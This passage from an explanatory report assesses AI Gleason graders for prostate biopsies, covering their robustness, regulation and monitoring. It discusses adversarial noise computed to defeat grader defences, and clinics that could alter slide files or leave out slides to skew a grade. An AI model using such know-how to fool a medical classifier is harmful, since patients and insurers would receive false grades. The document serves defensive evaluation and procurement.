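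This defence carries an additional risk for Gleason grading, because a diffusion model fills in what it has removed with whatever is typical of its training images. If most of those images show well-formed glands, the model might close the gap in a poorly formed one, and the grader would then assign pattern 3 instead of pattern 4. Developers who use this defence should therefore report how often it switches the grade between these patterns on unattacked cores.

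Some defences add small trained components to the foundation model. Wang and colleagues tested one of these, robustness tokens, which are extra inputs that a transformer processes along with the image tiles. Accuracy on clean patches hardly changed. Under attack, UNI2-h's accuracy rose only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and Prov-GigaPath's fell from 48.7% to 10.0%. Testing only on clean images would not have revealed that the defence made Prov-GigaPath much easier to attack.

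### Attackers who know the defence

A defence may stop existing adversarial noise only because that noise was computed for a system without the defence. Once a laboratory installs a filter, an attacker can compute new noise for the filter and grader together. Keeping the filter secret offers little protection, because vendors describe their image processing in manuals and articles, and staff know about it.

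When Wang and colleagues designed a new pattern to account for the smoothing filter, accuracy dropped sharply in all seven foundation models even with smoothing applied, and the pattern was still faint. The earlier result alone would have led a laboratory to believe that smoothing protected its models.

In machine learning, proposed defences have often failed against stronger attacks. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Carlini and Wagner showed this for many defences in 2017. Testers have since come to expect attacks designed for the specific defence being tested. The developers of DiffPure included such attacks in their evaluation, but the right way to run them remained in dispute. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) examines the existing methods and recommends a more reliable one.

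A classifier with a randomised defence may grade the same altered image wrongly on one run and correctly on the next, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that the defence works. The tester should run each image many times and report how often the grade changes. A gradient-free attack such as Square is also a useful check, because some defences only hide the gradients.

### Checking the file instead of repairing it

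A laboratory can also try to detect altered images and refuse to grade them. Wang and colleagues trained two networks to recognise their universal noise. The smaller network detected 99.66% of altered patches and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. The larger network detected 99.78% and wrongly flagged 0.48%.

Even with these error rates, a laboratory would need a rule for when to treat a whole core as attacked. If the smaller detector's errors are independent, a clean core of 100 patches has a 73% chance of at least one false alarm. To detect noise that covers the whole slide, the laboratory could react only when, say, half of the patches raise an alarm. But that rule would miss an attack on a single patch, like the one that misled the slide-level models. The paper reports no tests of the detector against noise designed to evade it or against other kinds of noise.

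The glass slide is a better reference than any detector. If a detector flags a scan, Wang and colleagues recommend scanning the same slide again on site. A clean second scan suggests that someone tampered with the file after the original scan. If the detector flags the second scan too, the laboratory scans a reference slide known to be clean, to find out whether the fault lies in the scanner or the patient's slide. A laboratory without a detector can still rescan a random sample of borderline cores and compare the grades.

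Rescanning the slide works against any noise the attacker used, provided the attacker has not tampered with the glass or the scanner. It suits an insurer that receives only image files from a clinic, if the insurer has the right to request the slides. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file, can also reveal later editing if the scanner immediately stores it where the attacker can't change it. A checksum cannot expose tampering by a clinic that controls its own scanner.

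### Reading a robustness claim

A claim such as "the model lost only 3% accuracy under attack" is compatible with almost any level of safety. Answering the following questions makes such claims comparable.

| Item | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Organ and task | Did the test separate Gleason patterns 3 and 4, including borderline patches? | Nine colorectal tissue types, or cancer and benign tissue, are easier to tell apart. |
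| Noise limit | How many grey levels out of 255 could each value change, and did the noise survive saving? | The main 2022 limits were below half a level, and the 2026 limit was 20. |
| Attacker's knowledge | Did the testers compute the noise on the complete grader, including its defences? | Noise from another network is often weaker, and a filter that stops old noise can fail against new noise. |
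| Share of images altered | What share of slides did they alter, and of patches within each slide? What was the accuracy on altered slides alone? | With half of the slides untouched, a loss of 7 points can appear as 3.5. |
| Patch or slide result | Did they measure patches, cores or patients, and count higher and lower grades separately? | One patch can change a core's grade, while many patch errors in opposite directions can cancel out. |

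## Evidence to require before clinical use, and checks afterwards

A hospital considering a Gleason grader can ask the manufacturer for robustness tests, but the manufacturer will mostly have run those that regulators required. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence behind each new device of this kind, so anyone can check how much of it concerns robustness.

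### What the authorised products do

Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026), a consultancy's review from May, covers three FDA-authorised products for prostate biopsies, none of which assigns a Gleason grade. Leica Biosystems announced further clearances in August, but these were for additions to its general digital pathology range, including AI software that checks image quality (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products*, 2026).

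| Product | Status | What it does | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | FDA, September 2021 | Detects cancer and marks one suspicious spot | 71 slides rescanned |
| Galen Second Read | FDA, January 2025 | Detects cancer on slides first read as benign | 77 slides rescanned |
| ArteraAI Prostate | FDA, July 2025 | Predicts the 10-year risk that the cancer will spread or kill | 52 samples, each scanned 15 times |
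| Paige Prostate Grade and Quantify | CE mark (Europe) | Gives a grade group and measures the tumour | Kappa of 0.78 on 1,000 images |
| AIRAProstate | Runs on a platform that is for research use only in the US | Gives a Gleason score and grade group | None in the announcement |

The FDA announced Paige Prostate as the first AI software designed to point pathologists to the most suspicious area of a prostate biopsy image. The pathologist reads the slide first and then switches the software on. ArteraAI Prostate is used after a pathologist has found and graded the cancer. The laboratory uploads the slides with the highest Gleason grade, and the software reports the highest risk category it finds among them.

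Products with similar names can differ. Paige's American product does not grade, but a European one does, according to Sectra's software marketplace listing, *Paige Prostate Grade and Quantify*. Artera sells a laboratory test under nearly the same name as its FDA-authorised software. According to Acupath Laboratories, a New York company that offers the test, Artera's platform combines slide images with the patient's clinical data. The authorised software uses images alone, so the evidence in the FDA's summary does not automatically apply to the laboratory test.

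The European grader's kappa of 0.78 is also hard to compare with quadratic kappas because it is linearly weighted, so it penalises a disagreement by its distance instead of by the square of its distance. In the earlier example of ten cores, calling one grade group 2 core a 3 gives a quadratic kappa of 0.97 and a linear kappa of 0.94. Calling a grade group 1 core a 5 gives a quadratic kappa of 0.60 and a linear kappa of 0.75. A buyer should ask for the full table of grades, which is needed to convert one kappa into the other.

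### What rescanning revealed

The FDA's summary of the first product, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, describes a test in which three operators each scanned the same 71 slides on a different machine. The software flagged all 35 cancer slides as suspicious in every scan. On the 36 benign slides, it was right in 101 of 108 scans (93.5%).

The flip rate is higher than that percentage. The software was right on all three scans for only 30 of the 36 benign slides. It gave seven wrong answers across the other six slides, so each of those must also have had at least one right answer. The result for six benign slides (17%) therefore depended on which scanner and operator produced the image.

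Some of this variation occurs even when the scanner stays the same. When one operator scanned the slides three times on one machine, the result changed for three or four of the 36 benign slides. The test was too small to show whether changing scanners increased the variation.

For Galen Second Read, the FDA (2025) gives only the total number of correct results for each scan. In three scans on one machine, the software was right on 33, 35 and 33 of the 38 benign slides. The result must have changed for at least two slides, but it could have changed for more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

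Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate*, a copy of the FDA's summary for the third product, contains the most informative rescanning test. Three American sites together scanned each of 52 samples 15 times, all on the same scanner model. Artera deliberately included six samples close to the cut-offs between low, intermediate and high risk. All six changed category in at least one scan, compared with one of the other 46. For three of these seven samples, every scan at the third site gave a different category from the one the sample received most often.

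Two of those three moved between intermediate and high risk. In the study of 886 men that supported the authorisation, the estimated 10-year risk of the cancer spreading was 6.6% in the intermediate category and 28.1% in the high one. A Gleason grader has similar cut-offs, so its results would look almost perfect in a rescanning test that included few cores near a grade boundary.

Paige's main accuracy study included slides from the developer's centre and 217 outside sites. The software raised false alarms on 3.3% of benign slides from the developer's centre and 8.1% of those from outside sites. According to the FDA's summary, scan blur, pen marks and other artefacts caused the false alarms. A single scanner produced all the images, so the study tested the software on other laboratories' slides but not on their scanners.

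None of the three summaries lists an analytical study of rotation, simulated image faults or adversarial noise. The manufacturers may have run such tests privately, and a hospital can ask for the results.

### What American rules require

Paige's authorisation created a regulation that also covers Galen. The manufacturer must train on slides that represent different fixation times, processing methods, sites and patients. It must use challenging cases to measure how much results vary between operators, scanners and sites. The label must describe situations where the device may fail, such as poor image quality.

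The regulation requires performance that is "acceptable, as determined by FDA", but sets no maximum flip rate. It does not mention rotation or adversarial noise, although the manufacturer's security plan must address corrupted image data. That wording could cover a deliberately altered slide file, but it does not require a test with noise computed from the model.

Precedent influences how much testing manufacturers do. Galen reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Ibex, Galen's manufacturer, compared it with Paige Prostate and tested its precision on 77 rescanned slides, close to the 71 used for Paige Prostate. Manufacturers that follow this route have little reason to test a new product more than the one before it.

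FDA guidance goes further than the regulation, but manufacturers do not have to follow it. Al-Faruque's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025) describes a draft that covers a product from its design to its use in hospitals, including threats such as poisoned training data and inputs altered to mislead a model. Law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says the FDA increasingly expects manufacturers to watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as slides or patients change. BABL AI's *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the document was still a draft on 30 September 2025, so a buyer should check its current status before quoting it in a contract.

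The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers planned changes to a model. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

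ArteraAI Prostate has a plan of this kind for adding scanners. The FDA's letter allows the company to qualify other cleared scanners by following the agreed procedure. A hospital with one of the added scanners should ask for the results of that qualification, since the FDA's original summary covers only the Philips model.

Security is the area where manufacturers have firm legal duties. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* (2026) explains that section 524B of the American device law requires them to maintain processes that keep the device secure and to list its software components. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a version from June 2025, is the current guidance on how to show compliance. The list covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The statute does not mention pretrained weights, so the hospital should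 separately ask which foundation model the grader uses and where the manufacturer got it.

### What European rules require

The European Union regulates prostate graders as in vitro diagnostic devices under Regulation (EU) 2017/746. Software for diagnosing or staging cancer falls in class C, the second-highest risk class, and an independent body must assess it. The manufacturer must show that the software is accurate, repeatable (the same result under the same conditions) and reproducible (the same result under different conditions). The software must also perform reliably and resist unauthorised access. The regulation sets no minimum number of scanners to test and no limit on how many grades may change.

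The older European rules let manufacturers certify most diagnostic software themselves. Under transitional arrangements from 2024, class C products certified that way can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their manufacturers meet interim deadlines. A hospital that sees a CE mark on a grader should therefore ask which rules the grader was certified under.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that AI-based diagnostics remain in that group. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the manufacturer must state the accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must also take measures against poisoned training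 data or pretrained components, and against adversarial examples.

This is the most explicit legal duty on adversarial attacks that will cover a Gleason grader, but it does not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the later date applies to medical technologies, which must satisfy both the AI Act and the device rules.

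Lawmakers postponed the duties partly to give companies time to obtain technical standards. The act does not define an "appropriate level" of robustness, but those standards could. The law may also change before 2028, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

### Professional guidance

Laboratories usually start with the College of American Pathologists' 2021 guideline on whole-slide imaging, which recommends comparing the same pathologist's diagnoses from glass and digital slides on at least 60 cases, with at least two weeks between readings. If agreement is below 95%, the laboratory should look for the cause.

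The guideline is for pathologists who read from a screen, and its 60 cases are too few to test a grading program. A program that made no errors on them could still have a true error rate of almost 5%. The college's 2024 concept paper on evaluating machine learning in pathology recommends that laboratories test a model's performance in their own setting before clinical use. Neither document sets limits for rotation flips, image faults or attacks.

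### What to ask for

A hospital can request in writing the evidence it needs, in the order below. The right-hand column lists reasons to send the request back.

| Subject | Evidence to supply | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Specimen type, scanner models, software version, and whether the system detects, grades or predicts | Authorisation for a different scanner or function |
| New sites | Results from several hospitals that supplied no training slides | A patient-level split at the developer's own hospital |
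| Grades and scanners | A table of grade groups against the reference for each scanner | One kappa for all slides |
| Orientation and image faults | Share of cores whose grade group changes, with upgrades and downgrades separate | Flip rates for patches only |
| Attacks | A written description of the attacker, and a test of the complete system against that attacker | Noise computed on a different network |
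| Security | Who can change images, weights and thresholds, and how the system records each change | A statement that the data are encrypted |
| Refusal | Conditions in which the system gives no grade, and how often they arose in validation | Results that leave out the refused cores |

Because no regulator has set a maximum flip rate, the buyer has to choose one. For the eight lossless views of a core, the limit can be zero, because averaging the embeddings of all eight guarantees the same prediction for each. If any core changes grade, the developer should find out which part of the system causes it.

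Some grades change when slides are rescanned, as the authorised products show, so the limit on changes cannot be zero. A fair test compares the rate of grade changes between two machines with the rate between repeated scans on one. If 2% of cores change grade when the laboratory rescans them on the same machine, and 6% change on another machine, the change of machine accounts for about four percentage points.

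There should be a limit on how often image faults change the grade, at every level of severity at which pathologists can still grade the core. A reasonable limit is that fewer than 1% of grade group 1 cores move up and fewer than 1% of grade group 4 and 5 cores move down. Pathologists disagree with each other far more often than that, so this would add little to the existing uncertainty. But a patient's risk grows with the number of cores. If each grade group 1 core has a 1% chance of a false upgrade, a man with three such cores has about a 3% chance of at least one.

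A manufacturer can make an attack test look good by simulating a weak attacker, so the hospital should specify which attacks matter before testing begins. If clinics submit image files and stand to gain from the grade, the manufacturer should report results for adversarial noise that remains after the image is saved in the scanner's file format.

Encryption would not stop such a clinic. Paige's system encrypts images in storage and in transit to keep strangers out, but the clinic is a legitimate user and could alter a slide before sending it. A laboratory could also influence a result without altering any slides. Laboratories that use ArteraAI Prostate choose which slides to upload, so a dishonest one could leave out the slide with the worst cancer. An insurer that relies on such a report would need to check how the slides were chosen.

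### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tester scans 300 cores from 300 men and no grade changes. The true rate of change could still be about 1%. If a fraction p of all cores would change, the chance of seeing no changes among n independent cores is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/n. By the exact formula, Paige's result of no changes among 35 cancer slides on three scanners is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%.

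A test that allows no failures can also reject good software. The table gives the number of independent cases needed to show that the failure rate is below 1%. The last column gives the chance that a system with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a good system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

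The tester must choose the row before the test. If a team starts with 299 cases, sees one failure and then adds 174 more, it gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

The formula assumes independent cases, but patches from one slide are not independent. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number of patches is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patches per slide and ρ is the correlation between patches on the same slide, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 300 patches from ten slides, m is 30. If ρ is 0.3, the effective number is 300/9.7, or about 31. If none of the patches changes class, the true rate of class changes could still be about 9%, compared with about 1% if all 300 patches were independent.

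Cores from one man are also related, so the simplest design takes one core from each man. If the tester uses several cores per man, the analysis should treat the man as the unit. Making eight views of each of 300 cores does not produce 2,400 independent cases either.

The test also needs enough cores from each group of interest. If only 30 of the 300 cores are pure pattern 3 and none of them changes, the rate of changes in that group could still be as high as 9.5%. Because flip tests need no reference grade, a laboratory can search its archive for 299 men with such cores without asking experts to grade them again. It should still include cores from several hospitals for the result to apply elsewhere.

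### When the system should give no grade

A grader will receive some slides that it cannot handle, and the safest output for these is a clear message that no grade can be given. Galen follows a simple version of this rule. It calculates how much tissue each slide image contains and how much of that tissue is out of focus, and gives a cancer score only if both values are within preset ranges. The FDA's summary does not state the ranges or how many slides fell outside them.

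A Gleason grader needs more conditions than these two. It should reject slides from a scanner model or specimen type outside its intended use, and slides on which the software finds little or no tissue. It could also reject a core whose grade group changes between the eight views, which would catch some borderline cores that have no visible fault.

How well a refusal rule works depends on the share of cores the system still grades and the error rate among those cores. Suppose a grader is wrong on 60 of 1,000 cores, and a rule refuses 100 cores, including 30 of those 60. The system then grades 90% of cores, and its error rate falls from 6% to 3.3% (30 of 900). Refusing 100 cores at random would leave the rate at 6% on average.

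A developer can make almost any grader look accurate by having it refuse enough slides, so accuracy and refusal rate should be reported together. The share of men with at least one refused core is also much higher than the share of cores refused. If the system refuses 3% of cores, each independently of the others, about 31% of men with 12 cores will have at least one refused. A pathologist has to grade the refused cores unaided, so the laboratory must have enough staff to do it.

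Galen gives no additional output for slides that it rates as unlikely to contain cancer. If a slide that the software had rejected also appeared without a score or a warning, a pathologist could mistake it for one that had been cleared. Before installing such a system, the laboratory should run a blurred slide and an almost empty one through it and check what the pathologist sees.

Software that checks image quality before grading can make refusals to grade more consistent. Techcyte, a digital pathology company, is adding a program called AIRAQc that flags out-of-focus regions, folds and missing tissue. If the laboratory uses a separate program like this, the developer should validate it together with the grader, because it determines which slides the grader receives.

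### Studies with pathologists and patients

Tests of the software alone do not show what happens when pathologists use it. In Galen's reader study, 12 pathologists read 772 slides with and without the software, and three of them read each slide. Their sensitivity (the share of cancers found) rose from 90.5% to 93.9%, but their specificity (the share of benign slides correctly cleared) fell from 91.1% to 87.9%.

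These averages cover large differences between pathologists. After seeing the software's result, one pathologist corrected eight of the nine cancers they had first misread as benign, while two others, who had missed six and five, corrected none. Overall, the pathologists corrected 41 of 113 missed cancers, but they also changed 36 of 1,027 correct benign readings to cancer. About half of the study slides showed cancer, and in a laboratory with a higher proportion of benign slides, the false changes could outnumber the corrections.

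Galen's other study shows why a hospital should ask for results per man. Among 347 men whose biopsies pathologists had first read as benign, the software correctly cleared 91.6% of benign slides but only 46.9% of the men without cancer, because a man is flagged if any one of his slides is. More than half of the men without cancer would therefore need a second look.

Both of these studies used stored slides. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes Articulate Pro, the main prospective study from 2025 and 2026. Pathologists at three English hospitals reported 1,049 cases with AI assistance, and mean turnaround time fell significantly.

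The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the result as evidence for a national rollout. The study partly supports this by showing that working laboratories can use the software. But it found five changes that could have affected treatment among 386 patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. The count also leaves out any wrong grade that both the software and the pathologist accepted.

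The ISRCTN registration for *ARTICULATE PRO* classifies the study as an evaluation of clinical care, not research. The study's endpoints did not include robustness to differences between scanners, image faults or attacks. The large international validation by Mulliqi and colleagues covers more sites but is retrospective.

A trial that addressed these gaps would randomly assign men to have their slides read with or without the classifier, and experts who do not know the assignment would review the final grades. It would also record blur, folds and refusals for each slide to show whether errors are more common on poor images. To detect harms that affect fewer than 1% of men, it would need at least several hundred men, and many more if unaided reading causes similar errors.

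### Reference slides after installation

Validation tests one version of the software on the scanners and stains in use at the time. All three American prostate products use locked algorithms, which do not learn from new patients, but the scanners, stains and supporting software still change. A laboratory can detect these changes by grading the same reference material at regular intervals.

It needs three sets of material, because each one isolates a different part of the process.

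| Reference material | When to grade it | Likely cause if a grade changes |
|---|---|---|
| Saved image files | Weekly, and after any software or server update | The software or its settings |
| The same glass slides, rescanned | Weekly, and after a scanner is repaired, recalibrated or replaced | The scanner, or fading of the old stain |
| New sections from stored tissue blocks | Monthly, and after a change of stain, supplier or staining machine | Cutting or staining |

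Paige and Galen both use deterministic software, which always gives the same answer for the same image. Any change in the grade of a saved image is therefore a warning, even if the new grade looks better. The cause could be an unannounced update or a lowered threshold. Rescanning a slide produces a slightly different image, so the laboratory first has to measure how many grades change in a normal week. New sections contain slightly different tissue, so a pathologist has to check that the cancer is still there.

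The reference set should include cores near each grade boundary, benign cores with inflammation or crushed edges, and a few clear examples of pattern 5.

The laboratory should fully retest the classifier with each update, in addition to the weekly check. The contract should require the vendor to announce each new version in advance, including changes made under a plan the FDA has already approved. The laboratory can then run the old and new versions on the same few hundred cores and examine any they grade differently.

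### Alarms, incidents and stopping

Reference slides cannot represent every patient, so the laboratory also needs to monitor routine cases. Tracking how often the software's grade differs from the one the pathologist recorded before seeing the software's result is better than tracking the share of men in each grade group, because that share also changes for medical reasons, for example when a hospital starts to biopsy only men with suspicious scans.

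Suppose the two differ for 10% of men in normal use. A standard alarm limit is three standard deviations above that average:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 men a week, the limit is 22.7%. If a scanner fault doubles the disagreement rate to 20%, a single week has a 29% chance of crossing the limit. Combining four weeks' results, or 200 men, lowers the limit to 16.4% and raises the chance of an alarm to about 91%. The laboratory should use both limits, since the weekly one detects a severe fault sooner and the four-week one is more likely to detect a milder fault.

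This alarm works only if pathologists record their own grade first. If they see the software's grade beforehand, they may adopt its errors, and the disagreement rate could fall while accuracy gets worse. A laboratory that no longer requires unaided first readings can still ask for them on a random sample of cases each week.

When a wrong grade reaches a report, or nearly does, staff should save the image file, the software version, the scanner's settings, the output and the pathologist's original grade. They should then rescan the glass slide. If the new scan gives the right grade, the fault lies in the first scan or its file, and the laboratory needs to check other slides from the same day. In its clearance letter for Galen, the FDA reminds the manufacturer of its duty to report adverse events, which the manufacturer can do only if hospitals pass on what they find. In Europe, the AI Act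 will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems and stop using them if they present a serious risk.

The laboratory should decide in advance what will make it switch the grader off. Reasonable triggers are any unexplained change in the grader's results on the saved image files, a reference test that fails again on a repeat scan, an alarm limit crossed without a medical explanation, or evidence that someone has tampered with files or settings. Pathologists then return to reading unaided, which requires enough staff with recent practice. Regular unaided sessions would keep up their skills and provide a fresh baseline for the disagreement rate.

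After switching the software off, the laboratory has to review the reports on men the software graded since the last successful reference test, starting with those whose treatment depends on a borderline grade. If the software grades 50 men a week, weekly testing leaves at most about 50 reports to review, while monthly testing can leave more than 200, some of them for men who may already have had surgery.
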